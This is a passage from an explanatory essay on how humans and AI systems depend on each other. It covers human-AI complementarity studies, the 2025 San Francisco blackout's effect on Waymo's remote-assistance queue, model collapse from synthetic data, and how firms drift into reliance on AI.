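A yellow cell in a supporter's column is a prediction that a second party will make the result more reliable, and experiments can test it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity as a case in which the pair makes a smaller error than either member alone. If a doctor misjudges 20% of scans and an AI system misjudges 15%, the pair is complementary only if it misjudges fewer than 15%. At 17%, the doctor has benefited from the AI system's help, but the AI system alone would have made fewer errors.

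*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "human augmentation" when a person and an AI system together do better than the person alone, and "synergy", or complementarity, when they do better than either alone. The cancer counts from S:t Göran given earlier measure neither, because they compare one radiologist plus the software with two radiologists.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with non-generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely individual results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Pairs did relatively well when the person was the stronger member. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the three researchers work, combinations were also more promising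 for creating content.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update to their first analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, covering only generative AI and sharing almost no studies with the first. Drawing on 420 papers, they found that people working with AI systems showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a shortfall of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52) against whichever of the two did better alone. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI system alone, which the second comparison requires. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall drops to 0.20.

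AI agents did nearly all the work for this update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. They accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments presumably used models that are now outdated. The average shortfall may be different for current systems, and results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular use.

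In the update, AI helped people most when it was better at the task than they were. This is compatible with the 2024 finding because the two findings use different comparisons. A person with a much better AI system can improve a great deal by following some of its advice, but still do worse than the system would have done alone because they reject the rest.

### Who corrects whom

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly when a pair beats both members in yes-or-no decisions. Their conditions are easiest to follow if the person answers first, then sees the AI system's answer and makes a final decision. If the person never changes an answer that both gave, the pair can differ from its members only where the two disagree. In those cases the person either keeps the first answer or switches to the AI system's:

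pair's accuracy − AI system's accuracy = rightly kept − wrongly kept

pair's accuracy − person's accuracy = rightly switched − wrongly switched

Each term on the right is a share of all cases. The pair beats the AI system if the person is right more often than wrong when keeping their own answer, which Campagner and colleagues call human correction. The pair beats the person if switching to the system's answer is right more often than wrong, which they call algorithmic correction. Synergy requires both conditions. If people sometimes reject an answer that they and the system agreed on, each right-hand side gains another term, equal to the errors this fixes minus the errors it introduces.

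Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies. In one, radiologists judged knee scans with the help of a simulated AI system. When they disagreed with it and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their accuracy rose only from 76% to 77%, while the system alone reached 80%. In another study, endoscopists judged videos of bowel lesions with a real AI tool. They were right 954 times and wrong 251 times when they kept their answer, and right 827 times and wrong 540 times when they switched. Their accuracy with the tool was 80%, compared with 77% unaided and 73% for the tool alone.

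Three of the seven studies showed synergy, and in all three the doctors were more accurate than the AI system to begin with, though in one by only a point. In the other four, the AI system was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that strong AI makes people rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

Their own counts don't fit this explanation well. In the four studies without synergy, doctors kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. They would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI system, so their main problem was relying on it too little. A simpler explanation is that a better AI system leaves fewer errors to correct and is harder for the pair to outperform. The type of system may matter too, since five of the seven studies used simulated AI and the other two, which used real tools, had the largest gains.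 But seven studies are too few to tell.

A doctor also can't use the equations to decide which answer to trust, because nobody can count the right and wrong decisions until the true diagnoses are known. Ferrario and colleagues raise this objection to complementarity in general, and add that the concept doesn't account for the size of the gain or the resources needed to achieve it. In one of the three successful studies, accuracy improved by about 1.5 percentage points, which may not justify much extra time per patient.

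### New information and double counting

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain why a person might keep or switch at the wrong times. For common measures of error, they prove that

gain from AI help = value of the AI system's new information − loss from misusing it

New information is whatever the system adds to what the person already knows. In one example, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. If one of them flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient and they rely on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%. Two flags together could therefore justify treatment when one alone might not.

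If both rely on the same X-ray and always raise a flag together, the second flag adds nothing, and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who took it for independent confirmation would put the chance at 83.1% and might treat many healthy people. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They measure overlap as the share of the AI system's clues that the person already has. If the system uses ten clues and the doctor already has six, the overlap is 0.6.

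The model then covers the case where an AI system improves while the person keeps double-counting. When overlap is low, the pair performs best until the system becomes good enough to do better alone. When overlap is moderate, a weak system makes the person perform worse, so the person should work alone until the system has improved enough to make the pair worthwhile. When overlap is high, the pair never performs best, and the work should pass directly from the person to the system.

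The 2024 result holds only if people don't get better at using AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind it and found that most gave participants few opportunities to learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Studies with such feedback showed somewhat more synergy, though the evidence is tentative. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also got feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't. Without feedback on which answers were wrong, people can hardly learn which explanations to distrust.

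Dividing the work may also help. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, by both comparisons, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They caution that this is a correlation, and that the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. Larger teams are even harder to assess. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that existing formal work focuses on one person and one AI system, while in larger groups the result also depends on who takes part, in what order, and how the group combines its answers.

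For the online shop, these findings suggest giving the engineer a task that the agent can't do. An engineer who reruns the agent's automated tests mostly repeats work the agent has already done. But if the engineer knows that the shop changed its discount rules last week and that nobody wrote the change down, checking the prices is likely to catch errors the agent would miss.

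## What AI systems need from people

The engineer who remembers last week's discount rules gives the agent information that it can't find for itself. AI systems need many other things from people, some far more urgently than others. The times below are rough because they depend on the system and on what its operator keeps in reserve.

| What people supply | What stops without it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
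| Electricity | All computation | Seconds, or hours to days with backup power |
| Help in unusual cases | The cases the system can't settle alone | Minutes |
| Goals | New work | When the current task ends |
| Legal permission | Any use the law no longer allows | The day an authority withdraws it |
| Maintenance | Single machines, then whole services | Hours to months |
| Human ratings | Correction of the next version's behaviour | Months |
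| Training data | Learning about anything new | Months to years |
| Chips | Growth, then replacement of worn-out machines | Years |

When a data centre loses mains power, it switches to batteries and then usually to diesel generators, which people have to refuel. A halt in chip production would take much longer to matter. Existing models would keep running, and data centres would lose capacity over several years as their processors failed.

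*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on about 16,000 graphics processors stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, but people still have to replace failed processors.

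Developers use human ratings, which are people's judgements of which of a model's answers is better, to train the model to give answers people prefer. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. A finished model keeps what it learned from ratings, so it would still work if all the raters left. AI systems also need goals from people. Goals take less effort to supply than ratings but are harder to do without, because even a coding agent that can divide a job into steps needs someone who wants the program.

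Regulators can stop an AI system that still works by withdrawing its legal permission to operate. After a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in 2023, regulators revoked the company's permit and it eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed a narrower ban in November 2026, barring Waymo's robotaxis from freeways because they kept driving into active construction zones. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, and its taxis may still use other streets, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

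### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's self-driving cars also need help from people from minute to minute. When a car is unsure how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote agent. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the agent recommends an action without taking control, and the car typically then moves on. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That many agents is enough only if few cars need help at the same time.

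On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E power substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights had gone dark by noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

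In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes the first hours as largely uneventful. At about 3 pm it began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and the agents fell behind. Cars stayed where they were while they waited for answers, some of them at intersections. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm and tried to park the cars or return them to the depot.

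The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026), giving the city's account, told the commission that the trouble began earlier. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Another Waymo car stopped an ambulance that was dispatched at 5:14 pm and arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was trying to reach a nearby fire. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about that car at 5:46 pm, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

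The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, when they could have been telling Waymo which cars to move first. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests (San Francisco County Transportation Authority, 2026).

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. The county authority reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which happened at least 63 times by the county's count. Waymo cautions that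 some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. This is probably an undercount, because dispatchers and bus drivers had more urgent work than filing reports.

### How a queue gets out of hand

A queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than staff can clear them. If both rates stay constant:

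backlog = (requests arriving per minute − requests cleared per minute) × minutes

delay for a new request = backlog ÷ requests cleared per minute

Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's agents can clear 40 requests a minute. If 38 arrive each minute, the agents keep up, apart from short waits when several come at once. If 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 30 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer, even though requests have risen by little more than half. Service can therefore look normal for hours and then fail quickly once demand exceeds what the agents can handle.

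Cancelling rides doesn't end the delay at once. If requests fall to 10 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by 30 a minute and need another 20 minutes to clear it. A lag like this may be one reason reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, although towing stranded cars also takes time.

Stopped cars can also create new requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, and speculates that poor handling of excess requests could make delays spiral. If every 100 waiting cars caused two more requests a minute, the backlog in the example would reach about 820 after half an hour instead of 600, and the delay would exceed 20 minutes. A real queue would eventually level off, because a fleet is finite and a car already waiting would not need to send another request.

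Waymo hasn't disclosed enough for outsiders to check how closely this matches the real backlog. At the March hearing, its representatives declined to say how long cars had blocked traffic or how many agents it had per car, though it had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier. Some experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Patchy coverage may have contributed, but a complete loss of contact is hard to reconcile with the number of cars that drove on after waiting.

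Waymo has since changed two terms in the formula. An automatic alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context so that they send fewer requests. In the example, halving the requests from 60 to 30 a minute would prevent the backlog without extra agents. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, which would increase the number of requests cleared.

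### What regulators did next

San Francisco asked the commission to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them with city agencies. In April 2026 the state adopted rules that cover part of this. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a requirement that companies respond to first responders within 30 seconds. One San Francisco employee had previously spent 53 minutes on the phone to Waymo's hotline. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, and remote staff must meet new standards. Before the rules, companies had set some of these standards themselves. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) questioned seven companies about their remote staff,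 and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that they tolerated different network delays.

These steps didn't prevent another jam on the Fourth of July, when some Waymo cars ran out of power in heavy San Francisco traffic and crews had to tow them away. Later that month the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The federal road safety regulator said it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

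Even so, in August the commission's staff let Waymo expand its service. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that the staff first asked how the company protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout and objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys, but the staff ruled that road safety was a matter for the DMV. That reading of the law is defensible, but it meant the staff approved the expansion without weighing the evidence the commission had collected about the blackout.

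California has also passed a law that will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that it takes effect in July 2028. None of these measures includes a finding on what caused the December backlog, and the main evidence on the cause is still Waymo's own account.

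### The data loop

A shortage of new human writing might take years to notice, unlike a shortage of remote agents, which shows within minutes. Language models learned to answer programming questions partly from websites where programmers answered each other's questions. If people now ask a model instead, they leave fewer public answers for the next model to learn from.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, measured the start of this process on Stack Overflow, the best known of these sites. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, activity fell by about 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China and to mathematics forums. Access to ChatGPT was limited in those two countries, and it was less useful for mathematics at the time. The lost posts weren't only duplicates or beginners' questions. However,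 the longer study of Italy's ChatGPT ban found that knowledge sharing on GitHub rose once access returned, so AI doesn't reduce every kind of public contribution.

A decline in human writing matters more if AI output replaces it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each of several successive models on the previous one's output. The models got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval buildings with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

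When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained on that sample can't pass the fact on, and neither can its successors. In one version of their experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in every generation's training data, and performance declined only slightly.

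Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers don't throw away their old data in practice, so synthetic text adds to human text instead of replacing it. They proved for a simple statistical model, linear regression, that this makes a large difference. If each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times the original. If each new batch joins all the earlier ones, the batches add ever smaller amounts of error:

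total error ≤ original error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

The sum in brackets never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow. The second batch makes up half of the data at that point and adds at most a quarter of the original error, the third makes up a third and adds at most a ninth, and so on. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast between replacing data and accumulating it.

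Retaining older text is a good answer to the fear that models will lose existing knowledge, but models still need people to supply new information. Text from 2022 can preserve a model's English, but it contains nothing about a programming library released in 2027. Someone has to try the library and report what goes wrong. People may increasingly report problems in private chats with a model, where the provider can perhaps learn from them but competitors and the public can't.

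The best models have continued to improve through 2026, without anything like the collapse seen in the 2024 experiments. Developers select and filter synthetic data, which was mostly not done in those experiments. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues projected in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that models would use up the stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. That period has begun, but developers publish too little about their training data for outsiders to tell how close they are to running out.

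### Is the dependence shrinking?

In some kinds of work, models can now learn without human examples or ratings. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a model that practised on problems whose answers a program could check. Its score on a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 71% with no human demonstrations at that stage. People had still written the problems, as well as the text the underlying model first learned from. The method is also harder to apply where no program can recognise a good answer, as in much of medicine or management.

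AI also does some of the research that improves AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%. Engineers had chosen the calculation and the measure of success. Vaccaro and colleagues left most of the work on their 2026 update to agents, but people again supplied the goal and some way of checking the result.

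Physical work has changed less. Software restarted Meta's training runs, but technicians still install processors, and electricians still connect the buildings to the grid. Waymo changed how its cars handle blackouts so that they send fewer requests for help, but a car with an empty battery still needs a tow truck. The new California law will increase the need for people by requiring companies to provide technicians who can go to the scene of an obstruction. It also requires remote drivers based in the United States, while about half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines.

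The help each machine needs from people can fall while the total rises. If each car requested help half as often and the fleet tripled, total requests would rise by half. AI systems probably need less and less human rating and research labour per task, but their total demand for electricity and repairs can keep growing with the number of machines. Capable robots could eventually reduce the need for people, but they would also need chips, power and repairs, so AI would have to run much of an industrial economy before it could do without people.

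### Could humans and AI become one individual?

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that as humans and AI grow more dependent on each other, humans might become parts of a larger individual that AI coordinates. They mean this literally, in the way that single cells became parts of animals.

Needing each other isn't enough to make humans and AI a single evolutionary individual. Fig trees and their wasps need each other but remain separate species, because figs still give rise to figs and wasps to wasps. According to Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, produce new combinations that resemble them, and differ in how many they produce. Natural selection could then favour traits of the combination, even if those traits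 harm its parts somewhat.

Complex cells, the kind that make up animals and plants, are the main precedent. They began when two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, joined together. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection on the combination does not depend on which part came first.

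One objection is that AI systems don't reproduce independently. The bacterium divided and evolved on its own before the association began, whereas companies build, copy and retire AI models. Rainey largely accepts this for today's systems. They persist and change through retraining, and they may affect which people do well, but no combination of human and AI has offspring.

He sees two ways that could change. AI systems might begin to replicate and evolve by themselves, and then become tied to humans as partners. Or society might adopt a rule that every child receives an AI system derived from those their parents used. The second possibility largely answers the objection, because AI wouldn't need to copy itself if institutions reliably did the copying. Rainey points out that parents already hand down devices and set up accounts for their children.

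That is still a long way from inheritance. Neighbouring children who use the same chatbot don't inherit different versions from their parents, so selection has little variation between families to act on. Providers also replace their models many times within one human generation. The conjecture is still possible, but it would require institutions that don't exist and would have to last for centuries.

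Rainey's business example could develop faster. A company might store its routines, training and decision rules in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and recruit people to work with it. Competition would then favour the companies whose copies spread best, and might also favour staff who comply with the system. Researchers could look for this by checking whether the new sites resemble their parent companies more closely than ordinary branches do, and whether the resemblance persists when those sites are copied.

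## How organisations come to need AI

A company can end up organised around an AI system through a few sensible decisions about procedures, sales and staffing, even if it never copies itself from site to site and nobody ever decides to depend on AI. A hypothetical insurance office shows how such decisions add up.

### From trial to need

Each day 100 claims arrive, and ten clerks settle ten each by hand. One clerk tries an AI system that reads the documents and drafts a decision. Trials like this often start with staff. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey in which 19% of workers said adoption came mostly from employees exploring tools on their own, while 11% credited guidance from the organisation. While trying the system, the clerk can easily close it and go back to reading the documents.

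The office then rewrites its procedures so that the AI system drafts every decision and a clerk checks it. All ten clerks still know the old way, and there are enough of them to handle every claim. They could switch back within a day or two if the office has kept the old forms and software.

Because the clerks now work faster, the insurer takes on another company's claims, and its load doubles to 200 a day. Ten clerks working by hand can settle only half of that. The insurer could still return to manual work if its new contract let it hand back the extra claims at short notice, or if it could borrow ten more trained people.

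Over the next two years four clerks leave, and the insurer doesn't replace them. With AI, the remaining six can settle all 200 claims. By hand they can settle 60, or 30% of the load. No clerk has lost any skill, but the insurer can't return to manual work because it would need 20 clerks. An agreement with the four former clerks to return in an emergency would help, but the insurer would need 14 extra clerks.

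Firms seem to shrink more often by leaving posts unfilled than by dismissing people. According to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, six in ten small businesses that use AI say they produce more work without adding staff, and firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. A manager who leaves a post empty because the office is coping may never ask how it would cope without AI, whereas one who plans redundancies has to consider who will do the work.

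The old procedure then falls out of use. The insurer cancels the licence for its old claims software, nobody updates the manual when the rules change, and new clerks learn only to check drafts. Even 20 clerks would now need time to rebuild the manual process. The insurer could prevent this by keeping the manual up to date and settling some claims by hand every month.

Finally, customers get used to a decision within a day, and rival insurers promise the same. The office then has less time to recover from an outage, although nothing inside it has changed. Returning to work without AI now depends partly on customers and rivals. If every insurer lost AI at once, customers might put up with delays, but an insurer that went back alone would probably lose them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a technology as infrastructure once others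 organise their practices around it, need access to it to take part, and can't easily replace it. The paper offers this as a concept and doesn't measure how many AI systems fit it.

### How long the office could hold out

The share of the load that the office could handle by hand is:

manual coverage = clerks × claims each can settle by hand ÷ claims arriving

When coverage is below 100%, a backlog builds up in the same way as Waymo's requests did in San Francisco. Suppose customers will accept a wait of ten working days. If the AI system stops and the clerks immediately work by hand at full speed, the office has this long before new claims face a longer wait:

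| Situation | Clerks | Claims a day | Manual coverage | Working days until the wait reaches ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 10 | 100 | 100% | Never |
| Load doubled | 10 | 200 | 50% | 10 |
| Four posts left empty | 6 | 200 | 30% | About 4 |

In the last row, the clerks clear 60 claims a day and the backlog grows by 140 a day. After a little over four days, the backlog is about 600 claims, which is ten days' work for the clerks.

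Suppose also that moving to another AI provider takes eight working days. With ten clerks, the insurer has just enough time to make the move, so its reliance on the first provider is optional. With six clerks it runs out of time, and the reliance is obligate. The four empty posts make the difference here, but the extra business had already halved manual coverage without any job losses, which a firm that tracks only its headcount would miss.

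If only 60 of the 200 claims are urgent, six clerks can settle those by hand every day while the rest wait, provided someone can pick out the urgent ones without the AI system.

### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a real mid-sized software firm through some of these steps. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

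The average active developer authored 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. The researchers also used difference-in-differences, the method from the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban, with developers whose AI use didn't change as the comparison group. Their main estimate from this method was that AI led developers to author 1.46 times as many pull requests. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

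Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Nobody measured how much the extra code was worth. The company also set no limit on what developers could spend on AI, so the result is closer to an upper bound than to an average.

Reviewers couldn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. To get back to 39% at the new volume, reviewers would have to comment on nearly twice as many pull requests as they do now.

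The share of changes that undid earlier ones didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against faults that take a year to surface, or against working code that nobody on the team understands.

Open-source projects show a similar lack of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

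The software company now uses AI both to write code and to check it, but it could probably return to working without AI more easily than the insurer could. The insurer's claims come from outside, whereas developers create their own pull requests. Without AI, they would write fewer, and the reviewers could presumably cope again. New products would suffer most, because adoption raised output by 44% in newer parts of the code but by a statistically insignificant 12% in parts from before 2022.

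The existing code would be a bigger problem. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and without the tools people would have to maintain that code themselves, including changes that no colleague had reviewed. The company never took the tools away, so how hard this would be is conjecture.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

The insurer with six clerks can't return to manual work, but it might replace one AI provider with another. Economists call a buyer or a whole market locked in when switching to an alternative has become too costly, even if the alternative is better.

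Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how a market can get into this position by chance. In his model, buyers choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. Suppose half of all insurers prefer provider A and half prefer provider B, and each insurer values its favourite at 10 and the other at 8. Every existing customer adds 0.1 to a provider's value, perhaps because other firms write more software that works with it.

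The insurers choose one after another in random order. If A happens to get more than 20 customers ahead, its lead is worth more than 2 points, and even insurers who prefer B choose A. Every later insurer then chooses A too. If more of the insurers who prefer B had come early, B would have won. Arthur concluded that the winning technology needn't be the most efficient one, that knowledge of supply and demand isn't enough to predict the winner, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies can't easily reverse the outcome.

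*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that a gauge is more valuable to a railway if connecting lines use it too. This applies less to AI models, because an insurer can use a model that no other insurer has chosen, while a railway with an unusual gauge can't run its trains on its neighbours' tracks.

Increasing returns are probably stronger inside a single firm. The insurer's staff have adjusted their prompts, or written instructions, to suit one model. Programmers have built software connectors that let the model read claim files and send decisions to the payment system. The security department has certified that particular product, and clerks have learned where its drafts tend to go wrong. Once all this is in place, adding another task is cheaper with the same provider, but each added task is one more thing to move if the firm leaves.

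These ties make up the eight days in the example. Suppose prompts take two days, connectors three and certification three. An insurer that had already connected and certified a second provider would need only the two days for prompts, within its limit of about four, so it would still need an AI system but could do without that particular one. The Pentagon had to do much of this work after deciding to remove Claude, which is partly why the removal took months.

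Staff habits are harder to quantify. He and colleagues found that a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. If some of that gain came from knowing one particular tool, developers would lose that part by switching tools. The company retired the coding tool Cursor in February 2026, after several months in which developers also had Claude Code. It reached its target two months later, so any loss was presumably small or brief. This suggests that a firm can replace one provider's tool even while its use of AI is growing quickly, at least if the old and new tools overlap for a while.

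Firms can also replace one dependence with another. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Such a firm depends less on a software supplier, but if only the coding agent's users know how to maintain the new program, the firm may come to depend on the agent instead.

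### How unchecked use spreads

Reliance can also spread from one colleague to another. A clerk who sees everyone else approve drafts without opening the documents may decide that checking is unnecessary, or worry about looking slow. Clerks who don't check can get through more claims, so the office can take on more work per person, which further lowers its manual coverage.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated this with 400 artificial workers. The tasks and the AI system were also simulated, and Biswas didn't fit the model to data from a real workplace. At each of 100 steps, a worker can solve a task alone, accept the AI system's answer, or check the answer first. Workers who check find out how good the answer was, while those who don't get a vaguer signal that makes the system look better than it is.

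Workers tend to choose the option with the highest value to them, and colleagues' behaviour enters into one of these values:

value of accepting unchecked = trust in the AI system − effort + s × share of colleagues who last accepted unchecked

The number s is the strength of the social pull. At s = 0.3, if all of a worker's colleagues accept answers unchecked, the odds that the worker does the same are about 20 times what they would be without that pull.

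Biswas ran the model with hard tasks and a poor AI system. With no social pull, workers checked in 29% of cases. With social pull at s = 0.6, they checked in 0.2%, although the AI system was no better. Checking fell gradually as s increased, which Biswas notes would be harder to notice in a real workplace than a sudden drop. When workers only learned from each other's results, their opinions of the AI system became more alike, but they didn't check less on average.

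Biswas then tried three remedies at s = 0.3, where workers checked in 4% of cases. Making checking much easier raised this to 12%, and weakening the social pull by 40% raised it to 17%. When workers could see colleagues checking, all of them eventually checked, but Biswas had given visible checking a pull of 1.0, more than three times that of unchecked use. Weaker settings brought only a partial recovery.

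The software company's reviewers behaved somewhat like the simulated workers. The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with a comment stayed at about three a month. Imitation could explain this, but so could a shortage of time, since each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. If time is the problem, showing reviewers how carefully their colleagues work won't help much, and the company needs more reviewers or fewer changes.

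### Using AI without needing it

Most firms that use AI have probably not gone as far as the insurer. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 89% of respondents' organisations regularly use AI in at least one part of the business, and that 44% are scaling it across the organisation. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the 2,473 small firms in a Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. All of the firms surveyed had been through the bank's business programme.

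Adoption figures also vary with the question asked. The US Census Bureau asks whether a firm has used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks, which leaves out much casual use. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put the employment-weighted share at 11% in late 2025.

None of these surveys measures dependence. The insurer would count as an adopter from its first rewritten procedure, whether it could return to the old one in a day or not at all. A US Chamber of Commerce survey comes closer, because it included questions about losing access. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 78% of small firms using AI said limits on access would slow their growth, and 75% said they would hurt their bottom line. However, the Chamber lobbies for business, and a firm that would grow more slowly without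 AI can still operate without it.

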